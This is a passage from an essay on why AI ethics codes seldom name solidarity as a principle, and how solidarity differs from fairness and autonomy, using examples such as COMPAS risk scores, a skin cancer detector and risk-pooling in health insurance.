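The review of 84 documents gives some support for this. None of the six documents in the solidarity group came from a company. Interests also seem to have influenced how companies treated other principles. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies wrote about fairness and bias much more readily than about discrimination, the term with legal consequences. When they explained who should benefit from AI, they tended to mention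 their customers.

UNI Global Union, the federation of trade unions, calls in its code for a strong social safety net, fair access to the benefits of AI, and corporate policies that make companies accountable for potential job losses. These demands cost employers money, some of which would go to the union's members. The contrast with company codes supports the general claim that codes follow the interests of the organisations that write them, although it rests on a single union code. It also means that a union's call for solidarity is no more disinterested than a company's decision to leave it out.

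Corporate interest, however, explains little of the count. Companies and their alliances wrote 23 of the 84 documents. All six documents that mention solidarity are among the other 61, a rate of about 10%. If companies had mentioned it at the same rate, two or three more documents would have included it, and solidarity would still have been the least mentioned principle. Fifty-five documents by governments, universities, professional bodies and others also left it out, and most of these issuers would not have had to pay for it.

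The explanation could also extend to codes that companies did not sign, since companies may influence those too. IBM, the technology company Naver and a digital industry association each had someone on the AI4People committee, for example. That committee still put solidarity in a heading and recommended a solidarity mechanism, so having industry members was evidently not enough to keep the idea out.

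A subtler version of the argument does not depend on anyone protecting profits. Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022), in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, argue that AI ethics takes private ownership and an individualist view of decisions for granted, so some options never come up. In their view, the debate considers what AI does to people as citizens and consumers but not as workers. Their search of an academic database for "AI ethics" returned 2,922 results, of which 58 were social science publications that dealt substantively with work and employment. Their argument would explain why public bodies, as well as companies, left solidarity out. But if it were right, we would also expect codes to ignore work, and a fifth of the documents in the larger review mention labour rights. Perhaps drafters thought of workers as people with rights against an employer, and seldom as people whose losses others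 should share.

### Principles for engineers

Solidarity may be rare in AI ethics codes because the codes are instructions for building products, and solidarity does not translate into an instruction. An engineer can follow an instruction to remove a customer's name from a dataset, but what the engineer should do about solidarity is less clear, because it exists between people and software cannot stand in solidarity with anyone.

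Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of the guidelines Hagendorff compared. He found it striking that the most frequent topics were those for which people had developed technical fixes, or could. For example, researchers have turned fairness into statistical measures, and large companies offer software that checks for bias. Almost none of the guidelines discussed AI in connection with care, help, welfare or social responsibility. They treated an AI system as a separate object for experts to optimise, and contained little about the relationships around it.

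Hagendorff explains this pattern with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's distinction between an ethics of justice, which she found more typical of men, and an ethics of care. The exceptions he noticed were reports that place AI in a wider network of social and ecological dependencies, all from AI Now, an American research institute led mostly by women. Women Leading in AI is also among the six documents in the 2019 solidarity group. But AI Now was founded to study the social effects of AI, so its reports would probably have discussed those effects whoever wrote them. And 41.7% of the authors named in the guidelines Hagendorff reviewed were women, or 31.3% without AI Now, so a lack of women can't explain why almost no guideline discusses welfare.

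The explanation from form also has a weakness, because few codes are written specifically for engineers. Jobin and colleagues found only three documents aimed specifically at developers or designers outside the issuing organisation. Some readers of the 24 codes that issuers wrote for their own people will also be engineers. But ten documents are addressed to the public sector, and a document for governments can easily include a call for a social safety net.

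A lack of measures cannot fully explain why most codes omit solidarity either. Dignity has no accepted measure and few codes define it, yet 13 documents mention it, and 28 mention trust. Measures of fairness may also exist because people already cared about fairness and wanted to check it. People who cared about solidarity could measure parts of it too. For example, an insurer could report how much more its sickest customers pay than its healthiest ones. In the warehouse worker's fund, that difference would be zero for people on the same wage.

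It still seems quite likely that solidarity was at a disadvantage in codes that companies and professional bodies wrote for their own people, because those readers could do little about it. Such codes make up perhaps a third of the documents.

### The same idea under other headings

Jobin and colleagues counted "access and distribution" as fairness and "common good" as beneficence. If these categories included ideas that belong to solidarity, a search for those ideas should find many more documents than a search for the word "solidarity".

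The review's references give an idea of how many documents deal with solidarity under the heading of justice. Its section on justice cites nine documents that call for fair access to the benefits of AI or more attention to how they are distributed, and five on the labour market. Several documents appear in more than one of these sets or in the solidarity group, so all three together contain 14 different documents, or one in six, instead of one in fourteen. Solidarity would then be level with sustainability and just ahead of dignity. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers may not have cited every relevant document, or lower, because fair access to a benefit does not always require anyone to give something up.

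The categories also overlapped more than the final table suggests. The warning that data collection might encourage "radical individualism" appears in the review's passage on solidarity and again, as a kind of harm, in its passage on non-maleficence. The review puts the union federation's demand that companies answer for job losses under sustainability. These choices are not mistakes, since anyone sorting so many labels will make some decisions that another reader would have made differently. Jobin and colleagues work at a health ethics laboratory and used the ethics literature to form their categories, and one of them, Effy Vayena, was also on the AI4People committee. They probably found it natural, as many ethicists would, to treat distribution as a question of justice.

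Drafters may have made the same decision before any reviewer did. *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* suggests that because fairness and solidarity usually agree, people have a "natural obliviousness" to the difference between them. A drafter who had written a paragraph on fairness would then feel no need for one on solidarity. The subtitle that Floridi and colleagues gave to justice is good evidence that at least one committee considered solidarity part of it.

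Whether the codes were right to place solidarity under fairness depends on whether fairness covers what solidarity requires. The explanation accounts well for the count, since it more than doubles the number of documents that include solidarity in word or substance, using only passages the reviewers picked out. However, 70 documents still contain neither the word nor much of the substance. The explanation also does not fully address Luengo-Oroz's complaint in *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* that few codes consider solidarity "upfront", because a demand for wider distribution may appear only in the middle of a paragraph about bias.

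### What users choose

Perhaps codes omit solidarity because nobody asked for it. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Benjamin Carroll and three colleagues report an experiment measuring how much users want the 11 principles from the 2019 review. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia.

Each participant imagined one of three situations involving AI: receiving medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course. They then chose between two AI systems shown side by side, each with four of the 11 principles attached. One system might offer privacy, trust, dignity and solidarity, and the other transparency, sustainability, fairness and beneficence. Each participant made 11 such choices, for a total of about 9,100.

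The researchers analysed the choices with a model that gives each principle a score. A system's appeal is the sum of the scores of the principles it displays, plus a random term for everything the researchers could not observe. The larger the difference between two systems' sums, the more likely people are to choose the system with the higher one. A computer then looks for the scores that best fit people's actual choices.

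Only differences between scores matter in this model. Every system displays four principles, so adding the same number to all 11 scores would raise both sums equally and change no prediction. The researchers therefore had to fix one score arbitrarily, and they set solidarity to zero. The other scores are measured relative to solidarity, so its zero does not mean that people thought it was worthless.

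Privacy scored highest at 0.226, followed by justice and fairness at 0.176, transparency at 0.155, and freedom and autonomy at 0.049. Sustainability scored 0.016, too close to zero to distinguish it from solidarity, so the two tied for last. The scores explain a small part of what people chose. The model reached 0.027 on a scale where 0 means it does no better than flipping a coin.

The researchers also sorted participants into groups with similar preferences. The largest group, 47% of participants, hardly cared which principles a system had, though they slightly preferred developers to take responsibility for failures. In each of the three smaller groups, sustainability scored clearly above solidarity, so solidarity alone came last among people with definite preferences. Solidarity did no better in Germany than in the other countries, even though it has a place in German health insurance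 law.

Solidarity may have done badly in the experiment because people were asked to choose a service for themselves. The description of privacy included a benefit to the person choosing, that "user data is secure & protected". The description of solidarity listed support for social cohesion, respect for workers' rights and a social safety net as a core principle. Most of these benefits go to other people, and it is hard to imagine what a social safety net would be in a system that assesses loans. Somebody could strongly support unemployment insurance without choosing a bank on that basis.

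The warehouse worker might similarly accept a cheaper policy that an insurer offered her because she is healthy, especially if her healthy colleagues were doing the same. She might also vote for a fund that everyone has to pay into regardless of health. These choices are consistent, because her vote binds the others as well. Researchers who studied only her purchases would record her as indifferent to solidarity.

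A survey that did not ask people to choose a product supports the same conclusion as the experiment, though less clearly. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) asked Americans to select the five most important values for AI systems in general from a list of 12 that included solidarity. In a representative sample, 76% selected safety, and more than 60% selected performance, privacy and accountability. People who work on AI selected solidarity, fairness, inclusiveness and dignity more often than the general public did. The researchers recruited most of these practitioners through an open call on Twitter, so people interested in ethics may have been more likely to answer. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that company codes omit solidarity because nobody in the industry values it.

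Timing is a problem for the idea that weak demand caused the gap. Most of the codes in the 2019 review came out years before either study, so their drafters could at best have guessed what users wanted. If they did, they were wrong about privacy, which users in the experiment ranked first but only 47 of the 84 codes mention. Otherwise, the users' ranking of principles is fairly similar to the ranking by how often the codes mention them, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 means identical. But the codes may have influenced users' preferences. By 2025, people had been hearing for years that AI ought to be transparent and fair, and much less often that it ought to support solidarity.

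### Telling the explanations apart

Inheritance and classification together probably account for most of the pattern. Drafters began with a short list of principles in which justice covered distribution, so those who cared about distribution wrote about it under justice, and reviewers later counted it there. The form of the codes helps explain why documents for engineers rarely went further. Authorship may have contributed, but the evidence for it is mostly that nobody has looked in the right places. Corporate interest directly explains at most a few missing documents, although it may well explain why companies did not want to add solidarity once others had left it out. Weak demand has the least support as a cause, but it could make the gap last if companies start choosing their principles by what sells.

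Some of these questions would take little work to answer. A researcher could search the data of Corrêa and colleagues for solidarity and its translations and compare the results by country. If Latin American documents mention solidarity no more often than American ones, then who wrote the codes doesn't explain why most leave it out. Someone could also reread the original 84 documents and check whether each one requires anyone to bear a burden for somebody else. That would replace the rough figure of 14 with a proper count.

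Interest and form are harder to separate, because companies usually have a motive to omit solidarity and also write their codes for engineers. Documents to which only one of these explanations applies would help separate them. Intel's public policy paper, which is in the 2019 sample, comes from a company with the motive but was not written for engineers, and it is not in the solidarity group. A professional association has less of a motive, but may still write for engineers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wrote a guide for them that runs to more than 100,000 words, according to Hagendorff, and neither of the two versions in the sample is in the solidarity group. These two examples suggest that both explanations may be partly right, but it would take a few dozen to show which matters more.

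Repeating the choice experiment with a different question would test whether codes leave solidarity out because the public has little demand for it. Participants would see the same principles but vote on a rule for every AI system in their country, knowing that the rule would bind everyone and what they would have to give up for it. If solidarity still came last, its advocates would have to admit that the public does not much want it.

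## How solidarity differs from fairness

Floridi and colleagues, the European Commission's expert group and the reviewers who counted the codes all treated at least part of solidarity as a matter of justice or fairness. If fairness already requires everything that solidarity does, they were right, and a separate solidarity principle would add no new requirements.

The philosopher James Brusseau argues in *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* that fairness and solidarity can diverge, using cases from medicine and the courts. But the conflict in those cases is arguably between two kinds of fairness. Health insurance is a better example, because solidarity there means that some people pay for others, which one common standard of fairness rules out.

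### Skin cancer and emergency calls

Brusseau defines fairness in the usual way, which goes back to Aristotle, as treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. He defines solidarity as leaving no one behind, which in practice means giving the most to those who have least. A lottery for a scarce treatment would be fair because every patient has the same chance, but it would not satisfy solidarity because the losers get no treatment.

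Brusseau's medical cases come from a group of philosophers, computer scientists, doctors and lawyers, organised out of the Frankfurt Big Data Lab, who examined and reported on AI projects. One project, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used a neural network to estimate from a photograph how likely a skin lesion is to be cancerous. A program called exAID then explained in medical language which features of the image contributed to the estimate. He says the image analysis works better on lighter skin. This is partly because light-skinned people get skin cancer more often, so doctors have taken more pictures of their lesions.

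Brusseau concludes that this disparity is fair, because fairness means treating unequals unequally and light-skinned and dark-skinned people face unequal risks. Engineers who cared only about fairness would keep collecting pictures in proportion to the risk. Those who cared about solidarity would collect more pictures of dark skin, perhaps until all six skin types on the standard scale were equally represented, even if this left patients as a whole worse off.

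In the other medical case, a Danish group led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg built software that analyses calls to 112, the emergency number, and alerts the dispatcher when it detects signs of a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can then send a specially equipped ambulance. The training data included plenty of Danish, Swedish and English speakers, but perhaps too few speakers of other languages. The Frankfurt group thought the software handled varied callers less well than the dispatchers did, some of whom speak several languages.

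The caller's language doesn't affect the patient's heart, so fairness and solidarity both support adding more languages to the software. In the end, the developers optimised it for the languages people commonly speak in Copenhagen. The EU has since decided to regulate such software under the AI Act, and *Recital 58* (2024) says that systems that evaluate emergency calls should count as high-risk.

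The skin cancer case is less clear than it looks, because Brusseau compares whole populations there but equally ill patients in the Danish case. A dark-skinned woman with melanoma is as ill as a light-skinned woman with the same tumour, even though melanoma is rarer among people with her skin colour. Judged by how it treats equally ill patients, the skin cancer detector is unfair too.

The case does separate helping the most people from helping the people the detector serves worst. Suppose that 1,000 light-skinned and 20 dark-skinned people in a region develop melanoma, and the developers can afford one more round of pictures. Pictures of light skin would raise the detection rate for light-skinned patients from 90% to 93% and find 30 more tumours. Pictures of dark skin would raise the rate for dark-skinned patients from 60% to 90% and find six more. Beneficence provides a serious argument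 for the pictures of light skin, because they would save more people. Fairness between patients and Brusseau's version of solidarity would both favour the pictures of dark skin.

### Two groups of defendants

Brusseau's third case is a dispute about COMPAS, software that Northpointe sold to American courts. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 to predict whether the police will arrest him again if he goes free, and judges use the score when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). Northpointe responded that defendants who were equally likely to reoffend got equal scores, whatever their race.

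Both sides could be right. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, in which 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B would reoffend if released. The software flags some people in each group, and a judge keeps everyone flagged in jail. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged would reoffend, and the software misses 35% of those who would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 300 |
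| Reoffenders the software misses | 175 | 105 |
| Reoffenders it flags | 325 | 195 |
| Everyone it flags | 542 | 325 |
| Non-reoffenders it flags | 217 | 130 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags | 43% | 19% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe would point out. But ProPublica would point out that among people who would not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be jailed as those in Group B.

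The difference follows from the reoffending rates. Let p be the share of a group that would reoffend, m the share of reoffenders the software misses, and v the share of flagged people who would reoffend. The software correctly flags p × (1 − m) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − v)/v people wrongly, which is two for every three when v is 60%. Dividing the wrongly flagged people by all the non-reoffenders, who are 1 − p of the group, gives

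wrongly flagged share of non-reoffenders = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

For Group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.65, or about 43%. For Group B it is 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.65, or about 19%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the shares must differ unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, every flagged person would reoffend, or the software identifies none of the people who would reoffend. Otherwise, Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica without giving up something else.

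Suppose the judge wants to bring the wrongly flagged share in Group A down to Group B's 19%. She cannot release only the people the software wrongly flagged, because nobody knows who they are. If she chooses at random, she has to release about 310 of the 542 flagged members of Group A, of whom 124 would not reoffend and 186 would. The share of Group A's reoffenders who go free then rises from 35% to 72%. Releasing the people with the lowest scores first would work better, but some members of Group A would still go free while members of Group B with the same scores stayed in jail.

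Computer scientists have many measures for such comparisons. *Fairness and Risk* (Baumann and Loi, 2023) sorts most of them into three families. Independence requires the same average decision for each group, so the software would have to flag the same share of both groups. Separation requires the same error rates in each group among people with the same actual outcome, which is roughly what ProPublica wanted. Sufficiency requires people who get the same decision to have the same average outcome in each group, and Northpointe's defence appealed to something like it. Except in special cases, no system can satisfy all three at once, so somebody has to choose between them.

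Brusseau associates Northpointe with fairness and ProPublica with solidarity. He calls ProPublica's remedy "blatantly unfair" because it treats defendants with the same criminal profile differently, but he also calls it exemplary solidarity because it helps the people who are worst off. He thinks the two principles are so different that they cannot conflict. On this view, nobody can give a reason for preferring one to the other that both sides would have to accept.

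### Two likenesses

Separation, however, is a standard measure of fairness, and its defenders can appeal to Aristotle just as Northpointe can. A man in Group A who would not reoffend has a 43% risk of going to jail, while a man in Group B who would not reoffend has a 19% risk. Both sides apply Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike, but Northpointe counts defendants as alike if they have the same score, and ProPublica counts them as alike if they would behave in the same way.

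Northpointe and ProPublica can therefore argue about it, contrary to what Brusseau says. Northpointe can object that a judge does not know who will reoffend, so she can only treat people according to the evidence. ProPublica can reply that innocent people in one group have a legitimate complaint if they go to jail much more often than innocent people in another. Each side should be able to understand the other's point.

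They can also argue about the data, since COMPAS predicts arrests, not crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will arrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and two defendants with the same score may not be equally dangerous. The software would then fail by Northpointe's own standard. Baumann describes a similar problem with software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It estimated need from past spending and so favoured white patients over Black ones. People with equal costs can have very different needs, so the choice to compare patients by cost determined who got help.

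Brusseau notes that computer scientists had arrived at 21 definitions of fairness, and attributes the number to a futile attempt to account for both fairness and solidarity. A simpler explanation is that people can be alike in many ways, so there are many ways to define treating like people alike.

Brusseau's definition of solidarity raises a further problem, because he takes it largely from John Rawls. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they make the least advantaged people as well off as possible. Applied to particular decisions, it becomes the worst-off-first rule, which requires choosing the option that leaves the worst-placed group best off. Brusseau reads Rawls as saying that the greatest benefit must always go to the least advantaged, but this is a different requirement. Suppose one design for a medical system would add ten months of life for well-served patients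 and four for badly served ones, while another would add three months for each. The worst-off-first rule favours the first design, even though most of the gain goes to people who were already better off.

Brusseau presents the difference principle as the alternative to fairness, but it is a central part of the most influential modern theory of fairness, Rawls's "justice as fairness". Brusseau has some support from Rawls, who thought the principle expressed the idea of fraternity because people who accept it do not want to gain more unless those with less also benefit. But if a theory of fairness can include fraternity in this sense, that supports the drafters who put solidarity under justice.

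The COMPAS case involves no bond between people, and nobody takes on a burden for anyone else. If a court released more Black defendants to equalise the error rates, white defendants would give up nothing, and the harm would fall on the victims of the additional crimes, who were never asked. Priority for the worst off can be justified without solidarity, and a judge who felt no connection with the defendants could apply it. The skin cancer case would involve solidarity if light-skinned patients agreed to wait longer for improvements so that the developers could work on dark skin, expecting dark-skinned patients to do the same for them.

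Brusseau comes closer to solidarity with an example from a play by Simone de Beauvoir. A town under siege does not have enough food for everyone. Rather than let some starve so that others can eat, the citizens decide to attack the enemy together, although the attack is suicidal. These people have a bond and share a burden. Brusseau turns the example into a thought experiment in which nobody should use the skin cancer detector until it works equally well for everyone. This would not help dark-skinned patients, who would lose a detector that finds at least some of their tumours. The worst-off-first rule therefore forbids it, so Brusseau's two versions of solidarity contradict each other. The problem also arises outside thought experiments. Baumann identifies cases in which constraints meant to make a system fairer leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

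### A hundred people in a fund

In health insurance, by contrast, members take on costs for one another. A fund might have 100 members who could each need a treatment that costs 10,000 euros. Ninety of them have a 1% chance of needing it this year, so each has an expected cost of 100 euros. The other ten have an inherited condition that raises their chance to 11%, so each has an expected cost of 1,100 euros. The expected total is 9,000 euros for the 90 plus 11,000 for the ten, or 20,000, so if everybody pays the same, the premium is 200 euros.

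Actuarial fairness requires each person to pay a premium equal to their own expected cost. Baumann and Loi trace the notion to the economist Kenneth Arrow and explain it as fairness in exchange, in which the insurer takes over a risk and receives money of equal value. By this standard, the 90 healthy members should pay 100 each and the other ten 1,100 each. The common premium of 200 therefore charges each healthy member 100 too much and each of the ten 900 too little.

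Actuarially fair premiums still involve some sharing. Most of the 90 will not need the treatment, and their premiums pay for the one who does. Baumann and Loi call this chance solidarity. They distinguish it from risk solidarity, in which people with low risks subsidise people with high ones, and from income solidarity, in which the subsidy goes to people with little money. The warehouse worker's health fund has all three. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) suggests that very few kinds of insurance involve risk solidarity, while chance solidarity is the norm, as in car insurance.

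Chance solidarity does not require anyone to care about the other members because, as Baumann and Loi point out, people who dislike risk will buy such insurance for their own benefit. Chance solidarity is therefore closer to exchange than to solidarity as defined here, which begins with the extra 100 that each healthy member pays. Aristotle's rule does not settle whether healthy members owe this extra amount. A premium of 200 for everyone treats people with the same risk alike, and so do premiums of 100 and 1,100. Actuarial fairness also requires people with different risks to pay different amounts.

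The common premium can last as long as nobody can tell the members apart. Better prediction breaks the pool in steps:

1. Everybody pays 200.
2. A rival insurer buys a model that predicts who will need the treatment. It flags 20 people, who include all ten with the condition but also ten healthy ones. The insurer offers the other 80 cover for 150 and expects to earn 50 on each.
3. Fifty of them accept. The fund keeps 40 healthy members and the ten with the condition, whose expected costs come to 15,000, so it has to raise the premium to 300.
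4. At that price, the other 30 unflagged members leave too. The fund now has 20 members with expected costs of 12,000, and the premium rises to 600.
5. A better model picks out the ten healthy people among the 20, and the rival offers them cover for 150 as well. The ten who remain have to pay 1,100 each.
6. More insurers buy such models and compete for healthy customers, until their premium falls towards 100.

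The model has changed only who pays. It has prevented no illness, and the expected cost of all 100 people is still 20,000. Nobody lied or discriminated by race or sex, and the people who left did so to save money. The result is what actuarial fairness requires.

The ten healthy people whom the early model flagged are like the defendants whom COMPAS flagged wrongly. They pay 600 because of a mistake, and a more accurate model removes their grounds for complaint. For the ten with the condition, greater accuracy makes things worse. Fairness and solidarity differ most clearly here, because better prediction corrects unfairness caused by error but also removes the uncertainty that the pool depended on.

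An insurance pool can break up even without a predictive model, because people often know that they are healthy. *Better Together?* (2021) describes how low-risk people leave a pool that charges everyone the same, either to join a cheaper one or to go without insurance. Economists call this adverse selection. A predictive model also lets insurers seek out low-risk people. Baumann and Loi argue that a single insurer in a competitive market therefore cannot commit to equal premiums. The state has to make healthy people join, or pay for the insurance out of taxes.

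The measures of fairness from the COMPAS dispute conflict here too. Suppose the fund has 50 women and 50 men, and eight of the ten people with the condition are women. The average expected cost is 260 for women and 140 for men, but everybody pays 200. Independence holds because both sexes pay the same on average, but sufficiency fails because women and men who pay the same premium have different expected costs. Baumann and Loi recommend sufficiency only for private insurance that aims at nothing beyond chance solidarity. An auditor who applied sufficiency to a public health fund would report the pooling as a bias in favour of women.

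### Pricing models and European rules

Research on insurance pricing confirms that satisfying a measure of fairness is different from sharing costs in solidarity. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared ordinary pricing models with models adjusted for fairness. Under the adjusted models, low-risk young women paid more than their expected cost and young men paid less, and several of these models reversed the original difference in risk between them. The paper attributes this to older women, who raised the average risk of women as a group. Young women therefore subsidised young men, presumably without anyone having decided that they should.

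In a case study, *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) compared four ways of sorting customers into price classes. Across the four, one measure of disparity between protected groups fell, while the differences in what pooling cost or saved those groups grew. The paper notes that this is not a general law, but the result is a reason not to assume that broader price classes will help every disadvantaged group.

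Insurers could also choose a point between the extremes. In *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose a scale from actuarial fairness to what they call solidarity fairness. Within a class of customers with the same ordinary risk factors, the lowest premium must be at least a fraction α of the highest. At α = 0 the insurer may charge everyone their expected cost, and at α = 1 everybody in the class pays the same. In the fund of 100, an insurer that broke even could satisfy α = 0.5 by charging 182 and 364.

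The scale works this way only if the law treats the inherited condition as a sensitive attribute, like sex or race. If the condition counts as an ordinary risk factor, the ten form their own class and pay 1,100 even at α = 1, because each class has to cover its own costs. A regulator would therefore have to decide which risks people should share before applying the method.

All three papers study models, so they do not show how many people insurers have priced out. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) found that actuaries had not fundamentally changed their practice, but that ideas of fairness in insurance were becoming more individual. It links this change partly to *Norris*, a 1983 case in which the US Supreme Court held that an employer's pension plan could not pay women less per month because women live longer. The ruling led to pooling between the sexes, but the Court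 based it on each woman's right to equal treatment as an individual. Some scholars argue that this reasoning helped to erase solidarity from insurance.

Baumann and Loi report that the European Court of Justice similarly ended the use of sex in pricing private insurance from 2012, and that premiums rose for everyone as a result. That would be awkward for advocates of pooling, who expect some people to pay less.

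The AI Act does not require pooling, although it classes pricing software for life and health insurance as high-risk. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, lists no other insurance software as high-risk, so software that prices car insurance is not included. The EU justifies the classification on the grounds that such systems can affect people's livelihoods, and mentions financial exclusion and discrimination. Exclusion at least comes close to describing what happens to someone who cannot afford a premium of 1,100.

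Amendments postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain a section on life and health insurance. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, says the guidelines will determine whether pricing models for these types of insurance fall under the rules.

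### Rewarding prevention

A good argument for risk-based premiums, which does not depend on actuarial fairness, is that people who pay for their own risks have a reason to reduce them. Zhang and colleagues mention this effect, citing economic theory from the 1970s. Suppose a smoker could lower her expected annual cost from 300 to 100 by quitting. With a risk-based premium, she would save 200 a year. In a pool of 100 people who share costs equally, her premium would fall by 2.

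The argument works only for risks that people can change. The ten members with the inherited condition cannot do anything about it, so a premium of 1,100 gives them no useful incentive. Even the smoker already has a stronger reason to stop than 200 euros a year. *Better Together?* notes that actuarial fairness does not depend on whether people are responsible for their risks, since insurers charge more for high risks either way to avoid losing low-risk customers.

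A pool can encourage prevention in other ways. It could pay for a course to help her stop smoking, and would gain 200 a year if the course worked. An insurer in a competitive market might pay for the same course and then lose her to a rival. High premiums may even discourage prevention, if people avoid medical tests for fear of what an insurer will do with the results. The argument that higher premiums encourage prevention is stronger for driving, where someone can reduce the risk tomorrow by slowing down. It supports charging for some conduct, but gives no reason to break up a pool over inherited disease.

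### What justice already covers

Insurance shows that solidarity differs from actuarial fairness, but critics can say that this contrast is easy to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the more general objection that solidarity is redundant. Philosophers already have well-developed theories of justice, fairness and equality, and perhaps everything that solidarity requires follows from one of them.

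A broad theory of justice does cover a lot. Rawls's theory supports more effort for badly served groups and taxes that benefit people with little. Philosophers who think nobody should be worse off through bad luck can defend the common premium of 200, because the ten did not choose their condition. Baumann and Loi themselves accept that making people pay only for risks they are responsible for would sometimes require risk solidarity. They also cite the philosopher Norman Daniels, who holds that justice obliges society to meet its citizens' health needs. And if free-riding is unfair, as Sangiovanni argues, fairness can justify making everyone contribute. A government that accepted these arguments could set up the warehouse worker's fund without using the word "solidarity".

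Justice gives weaker grounds for covering people who were careless. Suppose one member of the fund breaks his back while climbing without a rope. A theory that compensates only for bad luck has trouble explaining why the others should pay for his treatment, since he chose the risk. Daniels's theory can explain it, because the climber needs treatment however he got hurt. In a fund based on solidarity, he is covered because he is a member and would have paid for the others. So solidarity's demand to cover careless members is redundant on some theories of justice but not on others.

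Solidarity more plausibly differs from fairness in what people owe each other when the law leaves them free. In a realistic case, membership of the fund is voluntary, and a healthy newcomer can choose between paying 200 there and 150 at the rival. Rawls's principles are mainly about institutions, so under them the legislature should make membership compulsory. Fairness might give existing members a reason to stay, if the fund protected them before anyone knew how healthy they were. But the newcomer has not benefited from the fund, so she treats nobody unfairly by choosing the rival. She would still fail in solidarity, because she would want healthy people to join the fund if she had the condition.

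A critic can reply that one person makes very little difference. If a healthy member left the original fund of 100, the premium for the others would rise from 200 to about 201. Staying would cost her 50 a year and save each of them about 1. But if 50 healthy members who would otherwise have left all stay, they keep the premium from rising to 300. Solidarity therefore includes the expectation that others will stay too.

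If the government paid the ten members' extra costs out of oil revenue, the distribution might be perfectly just, but there would be no solidarity in it, because nobody would be bearing a cost for anyone else. The ten seem to have no reason to mind as long as the money arrives. The lack of solidarity would matter if the oil ran out, because the fund would then depend on whether healthy people were willing to pay. Solidarity is valuable here as a motive that keeps just institutions going.

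Defenders of solidarity can also reply to the objection as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a concept can remain useful even if a more general moral idea explains it. Solidarity could also explain justice, and *Solidarity as Joint Action* examines in what sense social justice is itself a demand of solidarity. If citizens owe each other health cover because they maintain a society together, a theory of justice that ignored that bond would leave out the reason for the duty.

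If "fairness" means a broad theory of justice, it therefore already covers most of the content of solidarity. But AI codes often use the word more narrowly. The fairness requirement of the European Commission's expert group, for example, is about bias, accessibility and participation. An insurer that charged some customers 100 and others 1,100 could meet most of it if its pricing were equally accurate for every ethnic group. Drafters who object to those premiums could add a principle of solidarity, but they could also write under fairness that insurers should not use AI to split risk pools, which would be more informative to an insurer than the word "solidarity".

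## How solidarity differs from autonomy

An insurer could offer the 100 members of the health fund a premium of 100 euros if they share a genetic test showing that they do not have the inherited condition. The 90 healthy members would agree because they would save 100 euros a year. The ten with the condition would refuse, but once everyone else had shared a test, the insurer could guess why and charge them 1,100 euros each. These ten would lose both their secret and their affordable cover, even though the insurer had used nobody's data without permission.

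For AI systems, autonomy mostly means that an organisation asks people before using their data, gives them a real choice and does not manipulate them. The insurer asked and manipulated no one. One could reasonably argue, on grounds of autonomy, that the law should forbid insurers to ask, because the ten had no real choice when refusing was as bad for them as agreeing. But such a ban would give healthy members no reason to stay in the fund when a cheaper insurer comes along. Autonomy is about who gets to decide, and it offers little guidance on who should bear the cost when everyone has decided freely and some people end up badly off.

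### What consent does not cover

Data protection laws often rely on consent. The first took effect in the German state of Hesse in 1970, and *Data Solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022) counts 137 countries that have since adopted one. Some of its criticisms concern how organisations obtain consent. People who have to agree to something several times a day stop reading, and some websites steer them towards the answer that suits the company. Barbara Prainsack's essay *Data solidarity* adds that people often agree to uses of their data that they know are problematic because they have no other way to get a mortgage or see a doctor. Someone who values autonomy would make the same criticisms, and better design and stricter laws could solve many of these problems.

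Data about one person is often data about other people too, which is harder to deal with. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and through them the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million users, most of whom had never seen the quiz. Genetic data also reveals information about relatives. If one copy of a gene variant is enough to cause the inherited condition in the fund, a woman whose brother inherited the variant has at least a 50% chance of having it herself. An insurer that saw her brother's test result would raise its estimate of her yearly cost from 200 euros to at least 600, although she never took a test.

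The people affected need not be related. Prainsack and colleagues give the example of a dataset showing that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on their mortgages. A bank could find this pattern in the records of 10,000 customers who agreed to a study, and then apply it to anyone it sees buying running shoes. Staying out of the study does not protect a customer, because the bank can find the same pattern without her data.

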